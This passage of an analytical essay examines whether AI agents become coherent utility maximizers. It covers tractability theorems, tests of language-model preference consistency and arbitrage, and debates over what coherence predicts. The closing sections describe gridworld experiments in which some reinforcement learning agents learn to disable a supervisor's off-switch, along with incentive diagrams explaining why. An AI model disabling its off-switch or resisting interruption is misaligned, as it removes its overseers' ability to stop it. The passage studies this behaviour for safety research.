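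Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing and proves that, under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, all rational and tractable choice takes this form. His condition, Hadwiger separability, concerns how many decisions depend on each other. It uses a graph with a point for each decision and a line between two points if the value of one result depends on the other. One can simplify this graph by deleting points and lines or by merging connected points. The largest group of points, all connected to each other, that can result may grow no faster than log n, where n is the number of decisions. When n goes from a thousand to a million, log n only doubles.

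The person choosing a city meets the condition easily, because she connects every purchase to the city but not to other purchases. The delivery agent could do something similar by choosing a carrier after planning its orders for each possible carrier. But the method doesn't help an investor who cares about a nonlinear function of total income, because for him every asset is connected to every other.

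### When satisfying the axioms costs more

An agent that can't maximize its objective in a reasonable time can either satisfy the axioms by maximizing something simpler, or break them and aim for results that are good enough. Camara proves that breaking them can be much better. For many objectives, including the square root of total income, no tractable way of choosing that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small, as the number of decisions grows. But a simple rule that breaks the axioms guarantees at least half. The impossibility result assumes a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

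A version of the example in his proof uses a machine that will draw one of 102 numbered balls. In each of 100 decisions, the investor chooses one of two tickets. The *private* ticket for that decision pays $1 if the machine draws the ball with the decision's own number, from 1 to 100. The *shared* ticket pays $1 if it draws ball 101 or 102. On its own, a shared ticket is better, since it has two chances of winning instead of one. A narrow bracketer therefore takes 100 shared tickets and wins $100 with a probability of 2/102. The expected square root of his income is

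(2/102) × √100 = 0.20.

If he takes one shared ticket and 99 private ones, he wins $1 unless the machine draws the single ball he hasn't covered. The expected square root of his winnings is 101/102, or about 0.99, so narrow bracketing gets him only a fifth of what he could have had. With 10,000 decisions of the same kind, he would get only a fiftieth.

The simple rule, which computer scientists call a greedy algorithm, is to make the decisions in order, each time choosing the option that adds most to the expected value of the objective, given the earlier choices and assuming that later decisions bring in nothing. An agent following this rule first takes the shared ticket. A second shared ticket would add (2/102) × (√2 − 1) = 0.83/102, but a private one adds 1/102, so the agent takes private tickets from then on and reaches an expected value of 0.99. The rule won't always find the best combination,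 but Camara proves that it gets at least half of the best possible value if extra income never hurts and is worth less the more the agent already has.

The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. As Bales notes, the closest thing to a money pump against such an agent only gets it to pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. So an agent can use the greedy rule without being open to a money pump.

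Camara also describes a rule that departs further from the axioms. It takes any tractable way of choosing that satisfies the axioms, compares its choices with those of the greedy rule, and keeps whichever are better by the agent's real objective. The combined rule never does worse than the original and always gets at least half of the best value. But its choice between two options can depend on what else is on the menu, so a dealer might be able to exploit it. In a case like the one with 100 tickets, he would have to take a great deal before the agent regretted using the rule.

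An agent that wants to avoid needless losses but can't find the best combination in time may have good reason to make choices that no utility function explains. The first premise of the coherence argument can therefore count against the axioms.

### What more computing power changes

If an agent faces decisions with two options each and compares every combination of choices, each extra decision doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, and one a million times faster only about twenty more. More capable agents will probably also take on more decisions. Camara says the difficulty is the same for a child and for an expert with a supercomputer, because it concerns how quickly the work grows.

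Camara's theorems rule out a program that makes the best choice in every product menu, however large, in a reasonable time. But they don't show that an agent will fail at any particular task. A fast computer can search the billion combinations of thirty decisions. As Camara points out, a program can also store the best answers for any finite set of menus.

A critic could also object that these results are about the hardest cases, and that real investments may rarely overlap as awkwardly as those in a logic puzzle. In *Tractable Choice*, a short essay from 2023, Camara replies with the example of a program that finds the best choice within a minute for 99 percent of menus but would need a year for the rest. A sensible person might stop the program after a minute and, if it hadn't finished, take something less good. This person would always choose in time but wouldn't be an expected-utility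 maximizer, because the definition requires the best choice in all cases. Camara concludes that the critic should object to the usual definition of rationality, not to his definition of tractability.

He is right about the definition, but this reply weakens his first theorem as an objection to a modest version of the coherence argument. Knowing that an AI system makes the best choice 99 percent of the time would still help someone predict its behavior. The theorem also requires exact maximization, so it doesn't rule out an agent that always comes close. The result about guarantees is harder to avoid this way because it compares approximate results. But it too concerns the worst menus, and it applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms exactly.

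The theorem also assumes that the agent must handle every product menu. Camara accepts that maximizing might be tractable on a smaller collection of menus, but thinks anyone who relies on this should say why only those menus matter. One reason might be that an AI system trades only in a few markets with simple risks. Tractability also depends on the kind of choice. Camara cites Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, who studied consumers choosing within a budget and without risk. They found that any finite record of choices that fits some utility function also fits one that is tractable to maximize.

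More computing power should therefore remove many of the conflicts described so far. The delivery agent needs almost no computation to settle on one price for a ticket once it notices that it has two. Conflicts are more likely to remain where many decisions depend on each other and the agent cares about their combined result, or where many models overlap and even checking whether they agree is hard.

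### Competence and accurate predictions

Accuracy may also bring a capable agent's models into agreement. An agent that is good at many tasks needs to know how the world works, and if all its models are accurate, they should give similar probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads to a new state with some fixed probability, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as a series of repairs, or a choice between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might be told to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success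 is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues show how to recover the environment's probabilities from the choices of any such agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then for n greater than 1 the recovered probability is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a simulated order arrives on time with probability 0.6, and the agent's chance of success is always within 4 percent of the best possible. If the agent is competent at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most √(0.48/48) = 0.1. For goals of up to 5,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01.

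In this method, an observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and sees which it tries. For instance, the agent might succeed if at most r of its next 50 orders arrive on time, or if more than r do, but it must commit to one of these at the start. If each order's true probability of arriving on time is 0.6, the best choice is "more than r" when r is 29 or less, and "at most r" when r is 30 or more. An agent that switches at 30 acts as though about 30 orders in 50 arrive on time.

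In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The theorem does not extend to goals about the immediate result of an agent's next action, because an agent can be perfect at these without revealing anything about the probabilities.

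This route to agreement differs from the coherence argument. The probabilities that Savage derives from an agent's preferences may be far from the real ones. Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities by assuming only that the agent is competent, without Savage's axioms. If each of the delivery agent's two models gave "on time" a probability within 0.01 of the true one, the models could differ by at most 0.02. On a $10 ticket, the dealer could then make at most 20 cents a round, and a margin of 10 cents would stop him.

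The protection is weaker for rare events. If the true probability of losing a parcel is one in a thousand, the same agent's estimate could be anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.0016, even with goals of 5,001 steps. Two models at opposite ends of this range would give loss rates that differ by a factor of more than four. A dealer could make little from one $10 ticket on such a loss, but the difference could matter a good deal if the agent were insuring expensive pumps.

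Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent might still price a ticket in some other way. In a second version of the result, the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be wrong, and the method recovers that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a single model, so it can't show that an agent with several will bring them into agreement.

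### Why accurate predictions don't settle preferences

Even one perfectly accurate model wouldn't make an agent's preferences agree. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, someone else supplies the agent's goals. The agent might pursue one goal that requires keeping a late order and then another that requires cancelling the same order, using the same probabilities for both. Nothing in the theorem connects the two goals or gives the agent a preference between them.

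Several earlier examples have the same feature. The bettor in Ellsberg's example can assign the same probabilities to both urns and still value money from them differently. Tversky and Kahneman told their students every probability. The investor with a loan knows exactly what each investment will pay in each scenario but has difficulty combining what he knows.

Accuracy removes one kind of conflict over values, such as when the delivery agent values a late pump at 40 in one model and 35 in the other. If the agent knows how likely each cause of lateness is and has a settled value for each result, it can calculate the right average and use it in both models. But it can't find out what those values are by making better predictions.

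The February 2026 follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem about predictions to agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment, and it requires competence at a narrower range of goals. But it also shows that an agent may be able to act optimally without knowing the true probabilities if it can't see some of the differences between states. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, its best choices don't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its behavior. An agent's models could disagree about such hidden facts without making it any less competent at its tasks, and training that rewards only success at those tasks wouldn't push the agent to correct them.

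## What tests of language models show

Training and accurate predictions might bring an agent's models into agreement, but finding out how far this has happened requires looking at actual systems. Researchers have mostly tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

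In most of the tests, the system answers one type of question many times, such as which of two outcomes it would prefer, and researchers check whether a single ranking explains the answers. This tests coherence within one question format. In a few tests, the system answers questions about the same thing in two formats, for example by pricing two flights separately and then pricing a swap between them. These tests matter more here because they check whether answers agree across formats, and the delivery agent would pass any test that used only its coarse model.

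### Forced choices and fitted utilities

The best-known evidence of coherence within a format comes from tests of 23 language models released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They made each model choose between two outcomes at a time. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

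They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for noise. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is better than y by 1 on average and both variances are 1/2, the language model should choose x with a probability of Φ(1) = 0.84.

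Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models looked more like expected-utility maximizers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Utilities fitted to the more capable models' choices also predicted new choices more accurately. For these models, the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

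Newer language models pass the same kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average. But the measured preferences didn't reliably work as incentives, which the paper calls a "utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also notes that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, and it cites a comparison of stated and revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence. A ranking that predicts a system's answers but not its actions is a poor guide to whether the system would lose money in trades.

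The order of the options also affects the answers. When GPT-4o has only a weak preference, it often picks whichever option is labeled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favors B. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a language model that always picks A counts as indifferent. They argue that always picking the same label does express indifference, since a model with no preference still has to give an answer. They also found that averaging made the utilities much better at predicting new choices. Their reading is reasonable for weak preferences, but averaging also hides some conflicts, because a system with one ranking for each order would look like a system with a single noisy ranking.

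### Whether one ranking is enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young think a language model's inconsistent answers may come from several coherent rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), they had seven openly available language models make four kinds of comparison: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The choices remained significantly intransitive even among questions with the same wording and order.

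Chawla and colleagues' statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens more often. Any single ranking has this property if the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then A beats B with probability 0.84 but beats C with probability only 0.69, although the ranking is consistent. Failing the test is therefore not enough to refute Mazeika and colleagues' method. A cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's does conflict with their method, provided the cycle isn't a sampling accident.

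Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model picks one of several rankings at random each time it answers. Similarly, majority voting gave Bales's company board cyclic preferences. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. Describing Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one ranking for the runaway car but about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the car took nearly five. These rankings may not represent values, however, because OLMo 3 7B's answers about city sizes also took nearly five, even though cities have only one correct order by size.

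Other evidence counts against the mixture explanation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five language models on 12 sets of moral stories, which varied in severity and order. A single ranking fit the answers in 36 of the 60 combinations of language model and set, though no language model's answers fit one in all 12 sets. Random switching between rankings did worse, and failed for every language model in at least half of its sets. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because a mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking does without fitting them exactly. If the mixture explanation is right for some systems, a patient dealer could exploit them by repeating an offer until a suitable ranking came up.

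Other researchers have varied the questions instead. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changes one statement by degrees and compares each version with the same alternative. For example, a system that prefers $50 to a kayak should also prefer $100 to the kayak. The paper uses the same forced-choice question as Mazeika and colleagues, and tests both language models that answer at once and ones that reason first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that language models can be coherent about economic content while responding to irrelevant features of the menu of options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models come from the language models themselves or from the survey design. They concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations.

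*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 language models moral dilemmas with two extra options, such as a compromise. All 12 chose the extra options more often when the prompt stressed resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. But stressing conflict resolution changes the question, so a coherent agent could change its answer too.

### Checks on probabilities and prices

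Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to agreement. They compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average utility of individual candidates winning, using each language model's own judgment of how likely each candidate was. This tests the second condition for agreement, that a coarse outcome should be worth the average of its parts. The two values were closer in more capable language models, which is good evidence that capability helps. The researchers also reworded their questions, translated them into six other languages and changed the labels on the options, and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated. But these variations kept the same list of outcomes, whereas the delivery agent's trouble began when it divided one outcome into three. A high correlation across hundreds of outcomes also leaves room for a few reversals, and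 a single reversal is enough for a dealer to exploit.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of what a person wanted and compared two formats for asking about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One format asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

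Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model predicts the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $360 for flight Y. If both cost $250, the price of Y would have to rise by $60 to make the person indifferent between them. If the language model predicts $20 instead, no single set of values fits its predictions. A dealer could exploit an agent that held Y and traded on these predictions by paying it $20 to swap Y for X, buying X from it for $300, and selling it Y for $360. The agent would end up with Y again and $40 less.

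Ford and colleagues averaged many answers to each question, so random variation can't easily explain the results. Within one format, they also compared the value of swapping one offer directly for another with the total value of a series of smaller swaps. They found large, persistent inconsistencies, particularly between the two formats, as one would expect if a system's answers were more coherent within each format than across formats. But the language models were estimating another person's preferences, so the results don't directly measure the models' own. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the person whatever he has bought, which is more plausible for small price differences than for large ones.

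### The arbitrage measure

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures conflicts between a language model's probabilities by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by trading on them. The model forecasts logically related events in separate questions, and its answers become the opening prices in a market. A trader who moves an event's price from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't; negative amounts are losses.

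For example, suppose a language model gives rain a probability of 0.5 and no rain a probability of 0.6. The trader moves the price of rain down to just under 0.45 and the price of no rain down to just over 0.55. He then gains about one cent whether or not it rains, so the score is 0.01. The formula for an event and its opposite is

−2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.01.

The delivery agent's two probabilities for "on time" differ by the same amount, but its dealer earned more ($1 on a $10 ticket) because the agent's prices stayed fixed. In Paleka and colleagues' market, prices move against the trader as he trades.

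Paleka and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.01 as a failure. They used questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed many of the checks:

| Check | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
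| If X implies Y, then Y is at least as likely as X | 27% | 18% |
| "X or Y" equals X plus "Y but not X" | 60% | 63% |

The last check is the first condition for agreement, that an event's probability should equal the total probability of its parts. A trader could guarantee an average profit of 11 cents on each set of questions in that check. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because a language model can give different probabilities when asked the same question again. Others may have occurred because GPT-4o wrote related questions that weren't quite equivalent, although a language model later reviewed the sets and removed those that didn't fit.

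More accurate forecasters tended to be more consistent. The correlation between average arbitrage scores and forecasting error was 0.62 for market questions and 0.49 for news questions, which fits the idea that accuracy brings probabilities together. But making forecasts more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. The program became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on other checks, so removing one conflict at a time may leave many others in place.

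These scores are out of date, because the newest language models in the study are from 2024. Ford and colleagues later found that conflicts between formats can still be large, but their results concern prices rather than forecasts and don't establish whether current systems would fail the same checks.

### Gains, losses and further information

Framing tests describe the same options in different words, such as a plan that would "save 200 of 600 jobs" or "lose 400 of 600 jobs". *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models chose the safe option under gain and loss wordings. It also varied how many cards of further information the models could see. The table shows the difference in safe choices between the two wordings, in percentage points.

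| Language model | No cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |

Without the cards, every language model chose the safe option much less often under the loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 5 percent of the time under that wording and 84 percent under the other. Such an agent might pay to switch to the safe option and then pay to switch back, as the delivery agent did with its late order. But further information greatly reduced the difference in four of the six models and more than halved it in a fifth model. Some conflicts may therefore exist only while a system knows little about its options. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

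### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A system can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a language model's error is inconsistent in this way. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it systematic. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is variance. In general,

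error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions they used a related formula that compares probabilities.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance still accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar.

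Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or grew, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance, but an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results support this less strongly than the phrase "more incoherent" suggests, because error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance. If a larger system reduces bias² from 6 to 0.5 and variance from 4 to 1.5, its error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 percent even though its answers vary less. The language models in the study also date from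 2025, and newer ones may behave differently on tasks of the same length.

Giving the same answer each time a question is repeated is a different property from coherence within a format or agreement across formats. The delivery agent could give the same price every time someone asked about "on time or late" and the same lower price every time someone listed the causes, and the dealer could still take his dollar by exploiting the difference.

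### A test with real trades

None of these studies had a dealer trade with a language model to exploit a conflict between its answers. Paleka and colleagues mention arbitrage against an inconsistent decision-maker, but only as a subject for future work. Nor did any study give a language model two decisions at once and score the combined result, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their students. The studies therefore leave open whether a system that gives conflicting answers would lose money, or would detect the conflict once it had something at stake.

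A more direct test would pose one decision under two descriptions and let the system trade. An experimenter could give it an account and a task that depends on how much money it has left, so that it has a clear reason to avoid losses. The test could then follow the delivery example:

1. In separate conversations, ask the system to price a $10 ticket that pays out if a pump arrives on time. Half of the conversations mention only "on time" and "late", and the other half list three causes of lateness. If single prices typically vary by about $1, 100 answers to each version would measure the gap between the average prices with a standard error of about 14 cents.
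2. Ask the system whether the two versions of the ticket pay out in the same circumstances. If it doesn't think so, it is pricing what it takes to be different tickets.
3. In a new conversation, offer to sell it the ticket under the description with the higher price, then offer to buy the ticket back under the other. If the average prices were $6 and $5, the dealer might sell at $5.90 and buy at $5.10.
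4. Make the same offers to other copies of the system without changing the description. Any losses here come from random variation, so only losses beyond these are evidence of a conflict between descriptions.

The experimenter should run the trades with and without a record of earlier trades. A system that loses 80 cents a round without the record but nothing with it may be using the record of what it paid to avoid losses, even if its prices still conflict. If it loses only in the first round, it has probably detected the conflict. Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions could test bracketing in the same way if the experimenter gave some copies of the system the decisions separately and others the combined gambles.

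Passing a test with a single money pump would be weak evidence, because two prices are easy to compare. A stronger test would add more tickets with overlapping conditions, as in the three-supplier example, and more decisions whose results combine. Camara's theorems suggest that conflicts will be hardest to remove in such cases, but only trials like these could measure how much money a particular system would lose.

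## What the weaker form of coherence predicts about behavior

The coherence argument predicts that an AI system will maximize expected utility and will therefore gather resources and resist shutdown. The question is how much of this still follows if an observer knows that the system is coherent within each of its models, but doesn't know whether the models agree. Critics already think that "it will maximize expected utility" predicts very little, even about an agent with a single model.

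### Utilities over whole histories

The best-known version of this criticism comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. He points out that any agent, even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches, maximizes expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot always does what its program makes it do, and 0 to every other history. The robot is certain to get 1, and no other behavior could get more. An observer who knows only that a system maximizes the expected value of some utility function therefore can't predict anything about what it will do. AI Impacts accepts this point, although it defends a version of the coherence argument.

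The construction also makes the delivery agent's trades consistent with maximizing utility. If histories in which it buys the ticket for $6 and sells it back for $5 have a utility of 1, then making those trades gets the agent exactly what it wants.

One remedy is to make utilities depend only on the state of the world at each moment, not on how it came about. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considers this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), with the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveler cares only about where he is and how much money he has, he has lost $150 for nothing, but if he can care about whole histories, he may like traveling in a circle.

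Ngo finds two difficulties with the remedy. One is that it rules out some sensible goals. A writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world in any one year may not show whether someone read it in all the others. The other is that the traveler never returns to quite the same state. He is a little older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip, and the axioms don't stop an agent from caring enormously about such differences. Ngo concludes that the claim has content only if we group states by the features that people consider important. (He later added a note that he was rethinking his definitions, but still stood by the broad argument.)

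Such a grouping is a small world in Savage's sense. So even when an agent has only one utility function, what we can predict from its coherence depends on a choice of model.

### When the observer can also choose the model

Shah's construction needs a strange utility function, but an observer who can choose the agent's model can explain almost as much behavior with an ordinary one. Suppose the delivery agent cares only about average cost and must choose between standard shipping for $20 and express shipping for $50. If the pump arrives late, a production line stops, which costs $200. The pump has a 0.4 probability of arriving late with standard shipping and 0.1 with express. The factory's insurer pays back $150 for each stoppage.

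| What the model includes | Cost of standard | Cost of express | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping charges | $20 | $50 | Standard |
| Charges and stoppages | 20 + 0.4 × 200 = $100 | 50 + 0.1 × 200 = $70 | Express |
| Charges, stoppages and insurance | 20 + 0.4 × 50 = $40 | 50 + 0.1 × 50 = $55 | Standard |

Whichever option the agent picks, an observer can name a model in which that option has the lowest expected cost. Banning utilities over whole histories doesn't prevent this, because the agent always has the same goal, which is to spend as little as possible. The models differ only in what they leave out, and the probabilities they assign don't conflict.

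Coherence within each model lets an observer predict the agent's choice if he identifies the model before the agent chooses. For example, if he has seen that the agent's cost sheet lists only shipping charges, he can predict that it will use standard shipping. If he knows only that the agent uses one of the three models, he can still rule out some options. A courier who charges $120 and is late as often as express would cost more than express in every row, so the agent won't hire him. The observer can then predict a list of possible choices instead of just one, and the list can grow with each additional model the agent might be using.

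### Resources as a fixed measure

John Wentworth thinks it is misleading to say that all behavior maximizes something. He says the theorems about loss concern resources such as money, and assume that the agent generally wants more of them, if only to exchange them for other things. An agent prefers X to Y, in this sense, if it spends resources to get from Y to X. If it could have ended up in the same place with fewer resources, whatever happened, it has wasted resources and isn't an expected-utility maximizer. The traveler who pays $150 to return to San Francisco fails this test. The test also applies where there is no money. For example, Wentworth expects the theorems to predict something about how a bacterium uses its limited energy while swimming in search of food, and biologists could find that prediction wrong.

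Shah agrees that the theorems have content once we specify which resources a system wants and assume that it doesn't care how it uses them. He objects to the abstract argument that a system must have dangerous goals because it is intelligent, since that argument leaves out these assumptions. His objection seems right, because the assumptions matter even in simple cases. For example, a tourist who enjoys trains could pay $150 for the same loop without wasting any money.

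For an agent with several models, Wentworth's reply works best when every model counts the same resource. Both of the delivery agent's models count dollars, so an observer can tell that it wasted a dollar by buying and reselling the ticket. But coherence within each model doesn't predict that the agent will avoid this waste. It makes narrower predictions. For example, while using its coarse model, the agent won't pay $5.90 for a ticket when an identical one is on sale beside it for $5.80.

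Wentworth also guesses at what a better theorem would look like. The agent would make decisions in many loosely connected contexts, and each context would affect the others only through a small amount of summary information, such as how much money is left. We call this summary information resources. An agent that wasted no resources in one context would keep as much freedom as possible in the others. Such an agent might gather money even if its models conflicted on almost everything else.

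An agent can be careful with money in each context and still do badly overall, as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment did. To avoid this, the agent would have to share information between contexts about its risks as well as about how much money it has.

### Preferences that the agent really has

Grace answers Shah that coherence depends on an agent's actual beliefs and preferences as well as its behavior, so an observer who can invent a utility function to fit some behavior hasn't shown that the agent is coherent. If the robot twitches because of conflicting urges, it is incoherent no matter how well some utility function describes the twitching. By the same reasoning, the observer can only use the models that the agent itself used. If the delivery agent compared only shipping charges, a longer list of costs that better justifies its choice can't show that the choice was coherent.

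If agents do have such preferences, AI Impacts suggests that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually resemble its earlier self with fewer conflicts. Suppose it has been indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. It will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and probably won't develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades or an unrelated desire. It should also become more effective, because working toward something one day and against it the next wastes effort. These hypotheses about what usually happens are plausible, but the theorems don't establish them.

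Ngo replies to Grace that nobody has yet explained what it means for a real agent to have preferences of this kind. Grace suggests in a footnote that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes in many circumstances. But that is another description of behavior, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and a similar score might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But he thinks the concept would mislead someone designing an artificial liver, because it isn't well defined for cells and tissues.

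The same doubt applies to models, because a neural network doesn't come with a list of the states it considered. It may be unclear what would make it true that the network used a coarse model on one occasion and a fine one on another. Ngo's objection is therefore strong against general predictions about machines nobody has built. It has less force when the designers decided what the agent would take into account, as they did in the simple systems researchers have used to study shutdown.

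### The off-switch in a decision diagram

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one in which an agent must walk across a grid to a goal. The direct route crosses a square where a supervisor has a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the off-switch, but reaching it lengthens the walk. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but an agent gets the highest reward by pressing the button.

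Whether an agent has a reason to press it depends on what its model includes. Here are two models of the choice of route, with arrows from causes to effects:

```
Without the switch:   route → length of walk → reward

With the switch:      route → length of walk → reward
                      route → off-switch → reaching the goal → reward
```

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for reading such diagrams when there is a single decision. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. If there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and utilities creates the incentive. In one of the paper's examples, a program recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may have a reason to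 change the opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, no path runs through the changed opinions, and the program no longer has that reason to change them.

In the grid, the model without the switch contains nothing for the agent to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal is worth 50, each step subtracts 1, and being stopped leaves the agent with 0. The direct route takes 7 steps and the route past the button takes 13.

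| Model | Direct route | Route past the button |
|---|---|---|
| Without the switch | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 13 = 37 |
| With the switch | 0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × 0 = 21.5 | 50 − 13 = 37 |

An agent with the smaller model takes the direct route, and an agent with the larger one disables the switch, though both maximize expected utility and want the same thing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the route past the button took 29 steps, it would be worth only 21, and the agent with the larger model would also leave the switch alone.

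Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested this with four reinforcement learning algorithms on simplified versions of the grids. Two of them, Q-learning and a variant of the Sarsa algorithm, learn as though the agent can always carry out its later choices. When the supervisor holds the agent in place, these two record the result of staying put and don't count it against the attempted move. Langlois and Everitt prove that, with enough exploration, they learn the best behavior for a world without interruptions. The other two, a different version of Sarsa and an evolutionary method, take account of what the supervisor does.

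In a second environment, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random.

| Algorithms | Disabled the off-switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Those that ignore interference with later actions | No | Yes |
| Those that take account of it | Yes | No |

The omission that made the off-switch safe also made the agent careless about damage to itself. The table gives the most likely behavior after training, but in some runs the Sarsa variant wavered about the switch, perhaps because of how the experimenters set its learning rate. These are tiny simulated tasks, but they show that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce more reward-seeking behavior. Langlois and Everitt add that an algorithm could behave well in both environments if its designer could choose which kinds of interference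 it treats as part of the world.

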